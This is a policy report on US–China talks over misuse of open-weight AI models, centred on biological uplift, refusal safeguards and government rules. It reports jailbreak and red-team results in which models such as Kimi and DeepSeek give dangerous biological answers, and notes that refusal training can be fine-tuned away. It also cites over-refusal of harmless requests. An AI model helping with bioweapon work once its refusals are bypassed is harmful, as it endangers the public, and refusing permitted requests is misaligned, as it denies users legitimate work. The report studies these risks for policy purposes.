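# US–China cooperation and competition over the misuse of open-weight AI models

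## Open-weight models and why their misuse crosses borders

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. The weights are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to a user. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help, permission or knowledge. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus, stays on servers the developer controls, and people use it through a website or a paid API.

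American and Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The two governments compete over these models, and in May 2024 they held their first official talks on AI risk. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China that after the 2026 Beijing summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, both sides signalled interest in AI "guardrails" and agreed to set up further official talks. One of the dangers is misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, especially by terrorists, criminals and others not acting for a government.

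Many people call these models "open source", which overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often publish the weights but withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the required account of its training data. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

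People usually change an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. They also compress models ("quantize" them) by storing each number less precisely, so that the file fits on a smaller machine. Both methods produce a derivative model. Most derivatives are harmless, such as a note-taker for a hospital or a version that works better in Swahili.

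### Who controls a model after release

The developer of a closed model sees incoming requests and can filter them automatically, ban a customer, fix a weakness for every user overnight, or switch the model off. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights permanently ends these options.

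| Control | Closed model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for misuse | The developer | Whoever runs the copy, who may be the misuser |
| Banning a user | The developer | A hosting company, for its own customers only |
| Repairing a safeguard | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer can publish a new version; old copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer | Nobody |

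Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard does stay with the file because it is part of the weights. But people who hold the weights can often reverse that training easily, and in some recent models it was weak to begin with. AISI's testers met little resistance from the two Chinese models they examined. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Users can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning fine-tuning eroded safety training and standard evaluations often missed the change.

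### One release, step by step

The Chinese company Z.ai put the weights of its model GLM-5.3 online on 4 September 2026. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, counted 410,100 downloads in about the first month from Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing models. One company's servers may download the same file many times, so this is not a count of people, but it is still a very large number of complete, working copies.

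Anyone with a copy can keep it on a private server, pass it on by disk or upload it elsewhere. China blocks Hugging Face, but Chinese users have their own sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Cloud companies also host copies and rent out access. When Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, tested an earlier Z.ai model and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it accessed them partly through two American hosts, Together and Fireworks.

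Open-weight models also spread through derivatives. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026, puts the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family at 151,448, with some 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day. The third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face was Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed and ready-to-modify form. Tracing all the descendants of a release would mean following copies of copies, many of them made by people who never dealt with the original developer.

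Eight weeks after GLM-5.3 came out, Epoch AI researchers reported that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, a finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. If Z.ai had tried to withdraw the model that day, it could have deleted its own files and asked the large hosting sites to remove copies and derivatives, which would have deterred some people who had not yet downloaded it. But it had no list of the people who already held the weights and no technical means of reaching their machines. A safer version would have replaced the old one only for those who chose to install it.

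A licence does not prevent misuse. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this case as an example of how little control such terms provide.

Most models on Hugging Face are almost unused. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a summary of the same summer report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and models with more than 100 billion parameters made up only 1% of historical downloads. Few models are strong enough to worry a security service, and few companies make them, which makes it easier to set rules before release. After release, a model's popularity does not matter, because a person planning an attack needs only one copy.

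### Why the publisher's nationality does not limit who is exposed

None of the steps in that sequence depends on where the publisher is based. Loke and Casper report that 41% of the models downloaded from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies, although China blocks the site. Chinese weights also cross the border in derivative models. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. In the Llama case, the weights went the other way, from the United States to China.

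A third party in any country can use an open-weight model released in Hangzhou to harm people in Ohio, or one released in California to harm people in Sichuan. A government can forbid its own companies to publish such models and its own citizens to use foreign ones, but it cannot control what foreign companies publish or who in other countries downloads it.

### The main publishers in late 2026

The leading Chinese publishers are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM). MiniMax and Xiaomi also release large models. Alibaba publishes models of nearly every size, while most of the others concentrate on very large ones.

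The American list is longer and more mixed. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family, Google publishes Gemma, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Two younger companies, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI, have released the large models Inkling and Trinity-Large, respectively. Amazon released its first open-weight model late in 2026, as UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reported, citing CNBC. Meta, whose Llama was for years the best-known American family, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service. It returned to open weights in August, as the Hindustan Times (2026) reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*.

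Chinese laboratories have led in the size of open models. According to 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), the largest Chinese open model in each of the first seven months of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while in five of those months no original American release reached 130 billion. Whether Chinese laboratories lead in use depends on the measure. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many different models, Chinese laboratories handled 73% of the traffic in the week to 3 December and American ones 19%, though those figures include both open and closed models. American models lead among the general public, with 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter, according to a Lowy Institute analysis cited by UA.News.

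Developers in other countries also release open-weight models. They include the French company Mistral and a Swiss public consortium that, according to Mozilla, released its weights, code and training data together. An arrangement between the US and China would cover most of the strongest models of 2026, but not all.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Dangerous capabilities usually appear first in closed models, where the developer can monitor their use, so the lag is the time left to prepare.

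Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results and applied a generous standard, counting the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model's central estimate must be higher, the lag is six months.

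Even six may understate the gap between open and closed models. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosts, some of which may run them badly.

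In July 2026 AISI, which measured only cyber skills, reported that two Chinese models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on seventy short tasks as the best closed models of February. On longer simulated attacks against a whole network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used only a few such networks. AISI also warns that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the much larger jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

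Whether the gap is really narrowing is uncertain. In October Epoch AI placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index, at the long end of AISI's range. Estimates of general ability run shorter:

- Mozilla, working from data on how long a task models can complete, arrives at about 4.4 months.
- Hugging Face's autumn report gives two to five months on some tests, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).
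- The engineer Sebastian Raschka dates individual releases and finds mostly two to six months, with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, as relayed in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. This official finding can be consistent with the figures above because the frontier moves quickly. Epoch's four months correspond to a difference in ability about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

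None of these numbers measures biological capability, and AISI says its cyber results support no inference about other capabilities. An adviser who needs a planning figure for biological risk can use four to seven months, but only as a guess.

### What openness is good for

The case for publishing weights is serious, and AISI makes part of it. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone. It can also adapt the model to its work, and no supplier can alter or retire the model it relies on. Researchers need the weights for some safety research, including some of AISI's own.

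Then there is the price. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. (Cheapness helps attackers as well, of course.)

For much of the world, the independence that open models offer matters more than their price. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that advanced AI needs. Countries outside that group can hardly train a strong model, but they can download a small one and adapt it. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and a tool that diagnoses cassava disease offline on a farmer's phone. Gomes also argues that restricting open models would push users towards unsupervised channels. His evidence is mostly about smuggled chips and employees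 using forbidden chatbots, and it does not show that restriction would increase misuse.

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's systems breached it in July 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that tools that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The benefits of open models are real, but nobody has measured them well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the wider economic gain from open-weight models in particular and had to reason from older work on open-source software.

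### Misuse, state use and accidents

American media reported that the agenda for the Beijing summit included three AI topics: misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, autonomous weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI systems. Loke and Casper note that neither government has confirmed the list. The list is still useful because it separates problems that call for different remedies.

Autonomous weapons involve deliberate choices by states, as does the alleged military use of Llama. Rules on publishing weights would do little to prevent such uses, since both countries can train their own models. Unexpected behaviour, in which a system does something nobody intended, occurs in both open and closed models, and the remedies lie mostly in engineering and testing.

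Publishing a model's weights makes the most difference to misuse by non-state actors. A terrorist cell or criminal gang cannot train a frontier model, and if it uses a closed one, the developer may notice and cut it off. The developer cannot do that once the group has downloaded the weights, and the victims may be American, Chinese or neither. States sometimes sponsor or tolerate such groups, and investigators may not know at first whether a state is involved. But neither government gains when someone with no ties to a state obtains a pathogen, and how worried they should be depends on how much a published model would add to what that person could already do.

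## How much biological danger open-weight models add

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic must complete several stages of work, and software helps with only some of them. The danger a published model adds depends on which stages stop people today and whether the model makes those stages easier. Researchers call this effect uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task.

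### The steps between intent and harm

Two kinds of AI matter here. Language models, the general-purpose systems described so far, answer questions and write code. Biological design tools are specialised models that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, traces how both kinds could be used, from the first search for information to the possible release of a biological agent.

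| Step | Possible help from a language model | Possible help from a design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Explaining and combining published research | Predicting what a change to a protein or genome would do |
| Materials | Planning what the work requires | Producing designs that DNA sellers' checks may not recognise |
| Laboratory skill | Troubleshooting, step-by-step guidance | Very little |
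| Production | Advice when something fails | Suggesting variants, which someone must still make and test |
| Release | Little beyond general planning | Almost none |

Models help mostly with the early work, which is done on a computer. The later steps require equipment, materials and what biologists call tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing the work, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Experts disagree most about how far a model can replace tacit knowledge.

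The added danger also depends on who uses the model. Chan and colleagues argue that a lone actor gains information and troubleshooting but still lacks skill and facilities, while an organised group can pool people and equipment and turn better information into practical ability. Insiders at a laboratory already have access, so safeguards inside a model hardly affect them. People with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask sharper questions and notice wrong answers, but most of the trials recruited beginners.

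### Trials with novices

A classroom exercise at MIT raised the first alarm. In less than an hour, chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens and suggested ways of acquiring them. The exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether a search engine would have done as well. Chan and colleagues describe two controlled studies that followed. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild gain, small enough to be due to chance. The research organisation RAND had teams draw up attack plans with and without a language model, and the two sets of plans were about equally viable.

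Later models did better, at least in written tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists past trials in which people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. An Anthropic laboratory trial found no uplift, but it had only eight participants.

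*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of computer-based work. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They were given problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours, and worked either with several leading models or with the internet alone; ten alternated between the two. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with models scored higher than experts who had only the internet.

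The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Everyone knew which group they were in, and a few participants found some of the questions posted online, but the effect is large and these flaws probably do not account for it. The more serious limit is that the study involved no laboratory work.

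In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They were given goals and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols or human teacher. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

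Three of the five tasks formed the core of the work, and only 4 of 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without (6.6%) completed all three. On the individual tasks, the group with models usually did a little better. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models, and they finished about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

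Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that using a language model makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it. The estimate for completing the whole core sequence was 1.32, which would raise the completion rate from the 6.6% seen with the internet alone to about 9%.

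This trial is the best published evidence on hands-on work, but people on both sides of the debate read too much into it. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result does make a very large effect unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

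The participants' habits suggest why the models gave limited help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better in cell culture, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. In the cloning task, models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and a beginner could not recognise the errors. Later models may make fewer such errors, and later users may ask better questions. But a real attacker would face many difficulties that the participants did not, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never required anyone to join the steps into one continuous project.

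### Design tools, and why two American reports disagree

Two American assessments from 2025 seem to contradict each other. The National Academies reviewed biological design tools and concluded that no existing tool could design a new virus. RAND researchers studied language models and concluded that they already increase the risk of biological weapons.

The National Academies asked whether AI can create something that does not exist in nature, which requires experts with good data and a laboratory to test the results. RAND instead asked whether AI can help a less skilled person reproduce something already known. A design tool could therefore fail completely at the first task even if a language model was already useful for the second.

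They also relied on different evidence. Whether a tool can design a virus is judged by what it has produced so far. RAND argues, in Chan and colleagues' summary, that tacit knowledge is a lower barrier than most assessments assume, and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a known live virus from purchased DNA. The claim about accurate guidance concerns the text a model writes, and Hong's trial shows that people given good text can still be far from a finished product. But the trial also gives RAND some support, because more than half of the people with only the internet taught themselves cell culture, which was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

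*BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models refuse biological requests, reports that RAND researchers similarly found, in other tests, that leading language models have substantial expertise in biology and chemistry that could serve harmful as well as useful purposes.

Design tools have advanced since the National Academies reported. Researchers have used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for phages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 of these worked in the laboratory. All were based on one small, well-studied phage. Chan and colleagues found no published case of researchers making and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI. To be a weapon, a virus with a working genome would also need to spread between people, cause severe illness and escape existing immunity.

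AI-enabled biological tools are often more open than language models. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 such tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools in that sample that the surveyors classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, though this is a percentage of a small group. The survey also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could obtain it, so developers were apparently not holding back the riskier ones. A US–China agreement limited to large language models would not cover these tools.

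### What open-weight models know about pathogens

The trials used closed models. The evidence on open-weight models comes mainly from exams given to the models. The fullest set is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for which the American company Reflection tested its own model, Beam, and twelve other open-weight models. Four of the tests consist of written biology questions. In three of them, the model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones.

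| Test | Expert comparison | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology, 200 questions | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems, 96 questions | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology troubleshooting, 107 questions | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, 100 questions | 31% | Beam, 61% |

On the human-pathogen test, even the weakest of the thirteen models scored 48.3%, well above the expert comparison. The top five models scored within one percentage point of each other, which is too close to rank them or to separate American models from Chinese ones.

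Experts generally answered questions in their own specialities, so their scores and the models' scores are not based on the same set of questions. Zhang and colleagues report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question in tests of this kind. Most of the comparison scores come from SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation that helped create several of the tests. A Chinese negotiator could fairly object that an American company used American tests to assess its Chinese competitors, but the models' answers would be easy to check because anyone can download the models.

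Reflection also gave the models practical computer tasks, including one about getting past automated checks on DNA orders. Kimi K3 scored highest, at 46.2%, and Beam never refused. This result is much weaker evidence than the examination results, because there were only ten cases and other AI models marked the answers.

In an earlier comparison, open-weight models performed nearly as well as closed ones. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI examined what the model could do if someone tampered with it. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about biological tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, did about as well as gpt-oss.

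That last fact made the release easier to defend, because developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond the models and information already available. Reflection did this too, rating Beam's biological risk as "Limited" relative to comparable open-weight models. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer compares its model with the last one published, each can truthfully report a small addition while the total risk keeps growing. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet alone, would avoid this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that most evaluations do not compare models systematically with any baseline, and that a comparison on release day cannot show what later modification will make possible.

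Governments have published less about biology than about cyber attacks. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only cyber capabilities. The Decoder reported that on one test of building software exploits, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models scored 76.2%. That gap is not a reliable guide to biology, where the skills and training material are different.

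Chinese developers have published few safety test results of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies and found model-specific safety results for 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the releases had results by launch day. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. The companies may have tested privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American companies.

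Chinese researchers outside those companies have been more forthcoming. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested 18 models from several countries. It reported that none had crossed its red lines, but it could not rule out that most had passed its lower warning line for biological and chemical risk.

### Developers' thresholds and the open-weight lag

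Some closed developers set thresholds in advance and add safeguards when a model reaches one. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. In 2026 Anthropic treated its strongest models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company was judging its own products, based on a mix of trials, examinations and expert opinion. Its judgements are still informative, because finding that a model has reached a threshold costs the company money and customers.

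A rough calculation suggests that the strongest open-weight models have probably reached the first threshold or are close to it. Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Zhang and colleagues note that the company's own novice trials contributed to the decision. Open-weight models usually trail by four to seven months, so their equivalents would have appeared between September and December 2025. Test scores are consistent with this estimate. When researchers first published the virology troubleshooting test in 2025, the best model scored 43.8%. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on Reflection's text-only version, which differs from the original but is close enough for a rough comparison.

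No large published trial has confirmed the calculation by giving novices an open-weight model. Hong's study comes closest. Its participants used Claude Opus 4 and other closed models of that generation with the safety classifiers switched off, which resembles running downloaded weights without a company filtering the conversation. If open-weight models caught up with that generation around the end of 2025, the trial's modest and uncertain result is a reasonable first estimate of how much open-weight models from that time help a beginner. It is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, and an even poorer one to what a trained biologist could do with them.

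The calculation has no starting date for CB-2, because Anthropic had not found a model that crossed the threshold. When a closed developer announces one, governments might have only a few months before an open-weight equivalent appears. They could have less time if the developer is slow to announce it, or more if the advance is unusually large. An open-weight developer could also conceivably cross the threshold first. There is also no common rule about what should happen next. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

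### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers can't monitor how people use a model once they have downloaded its weights and run it themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If the same people had been running downloaded weights, quite possibly nobody would have known.

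Refusal training, which stays in the weights, differs greatly in strength between developers. NIST's 2025 release *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. The requests were not specifically biological, and the release included triumphant language from the Commerce Secretary, but the gap is large. The American models included the open-weight gpt-oss, which suggests that developers can publish weights with much firmer refusals, at least against users who do not modify the model.

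Later tests found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the security company Mindgard got two versions of Kimi to discuss biological weapons, but did not establish whether the answers would work. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, said it was reviewing the findings.

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested fourteen open-weight and closed models for *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). On a set of 200 requests about biological misuse, ten of the fourteen eventually gave a dangerous answer to every one. The laboratory's attacks also worked on closed models, succeeding in 60% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 26% against Claude Opus 4.8. The study measures whether models comply, and provides much less evidence about whether their answers would help anyone. The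 laboratory claims in the abstract that it physically produced some of the designs, but states in the introduction that it did not carry out the synthesis, for biosafety reasons. It is sensible to disregard the physical claim until the laboratory resolves this contradiction.

Stronger refusals can also hinder legitimate work, such as vaccine research. In Reflection's own tests across all subjects, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones.

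Filtering the training data is more promising, because it keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model instead of training the model to withhold it. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the published model further, and Chan and colleagues reasonably conclude that filtering alone is not enough. Filtering still makes misuse harder, since an attacker must find suitable data and know how to use it.

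It is less clear how well data filtering works for large language models. Much of the worrying knowledge overlaps with ordinary medicine and biology, so broad filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate scientists. A model with internet access can also look up some of what was filtered out. Many developers have barely tried to remove this knowledge from their training data. Reflection, for example, filtered Beam's training data for personal information and sexual content, among other things, but postponed filters tailored to individual harms until future models.

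The surest safeguard is for developers to withhold part of what they build. They can publish a general model but offer a version with specialised biological training only through their own service, or release a design tool's code without its weights. Partial openness is already common. Of the 57 design tools in the survey, 82.5% had at least one open component, while considerably fewer were fully open. Withholding works only as long as nobody else builds and publishes the missing part, so restraint by either the United States or China depends on restraint by the other.

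### What a negotiator can claim

Open-weight models from both China and the United States now outscore expert biologists on written tests about dangerous pathogens. Both countries' models are among the top scorers in Reflection's tests, so the results support neither an American claim that the biological danger comes from Chinese models nor a Chinese claim that the worry is an American pretext. American negotiators can cite *An Early Warning*, in which a Chinese state-backed laboratory called AI-enabled biological misuse "a profound, near-term threat to global security".

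It is harder to say how much likelier an attack has become. Open-weight models probably give some help to people attempting dangerous laboratory work, but we do not know how much. The claim that AI makes novices four times as capable of building a biological weapon is wrong, because that figure comes from problems solved on a computer. It is also wrong to say that trials have shown the models are safe, because Hong's trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A probability for an AI-assisted epidemic does not belong in a negotiating brief, because negotiators could not defend it if questioned.

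There is a case for acting before release even without such a number. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it six months later, in February 2026. Open-weight models take about as long to catch up with closed ones. If governments wait for laboratory evidence about each generation of closed models, people may already have downloaded the open-weight equivalents before that evidence is published.

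## What each government wants from open models and requires of their developers

Developers of open-weight models have to put safeguards in place before release, so government rules matter most before then. Neither the US nor China has a national rule that clearly requires developers to test a model for biological danger before releasing its weights. California has a binding law that comes closer, but it covers only the largest training runs. Both governments have published a good deal about AI risk, and readers can easily mistake their statements of concern for legal duties.

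### American policy favours release

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 "resoundingly endorsed" open models as a pillar of innovation, according to Loke and Casper in The Wire China. The plan lets developers choose between open and closed release, and calls on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It favors them partly because start-ups and universities can build on them without depending on one supplier, and partly because American standards spread when other countries build on American models. Loke and Casper add that US officials worry about losing control of open-model technology to China.

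The administration's wish to stay ahead of China also limits what it will ask of developers. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of an order on AI and cybersecurity because he disliked the text. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

In its Action Plan, the administration acknowledges that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens, and gives CAISI a part in evaluating advanced models for such risks. But the scheme the administration set up for testing models before release covered only cyber attacks.

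### The June 2026 executive order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. Officials were to develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer could ask whether its model qualified and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The two would choose those partners together to strengthen critical infrastructure.

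Developers can decline all of this. Under Section 3(c) of the order, the scheme cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. That wording plainly covers putting weights online. The order does require federal agencies to improve their own cyber defences and the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those prosecutions rely on existing criminal law and take place after the harm has occurred.

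The law firm Ropes & Gray argues in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order is voluntary in form but builds significant institutions, and that it is the first time the administration has directly engaged with testing before release. That seems right for large companies that sell to the government and want to stay on good terms with it, but a small developer that gives its weights away has less to lose by not taking part.

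The scheme also suits closed models better than open ones. It assumes that the government sees a model first, trusted partners second and everyone else later, while the developer can still fix any problems the early users find. An open-weight developer can follow the same sequence, but it cannot recall the weights once they are public, and the order has no separate provision for that. The scheme would also miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology. CAISI could still test such a model for biological risk, but nothing in the order would prompt it to.

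In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a second set of voluntary promises by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police" AI development, and it creates no legal duty. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all publish open-weight models, so the promises could influence some important releases. Amazon, Arcee AI, Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab also publish weights but did not sign.

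### The binding American rules come from the states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic facts about a new model, including its intended uses, by the day of release and must report serious safety incidents to the state.

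Companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. When they release a model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but it cannot refuse permission to release a model. Each company chooses its own tests and sets its own limits.

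Many strong open-weight models probably fall below the law's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Most of the largest open models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and only that fraction counts. A model using 100 billion parameters at a time would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. Later rounds of training also count towards the total, but a model could well outscore expert virologists without coming under the law. Specialised biological design tools usually need far less computing power.

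New York's RAISE Act, whose final version largely follows California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law exempts a company for being foreign, but either state would have difficulty collecting a penalty from a Chinese developer with no office or assets in the United States.

These state laws may not last. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* connects the June order to an earlier one from December 2025 that also aimed to pre-empt state rules. The President cannot repeal state laws by executive order, but Congress can override them and courts can strike them down. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have reason to ask whether the strongest American safety rules will still exist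 when an agreement takes effect.

### Why Beijing backs open weights

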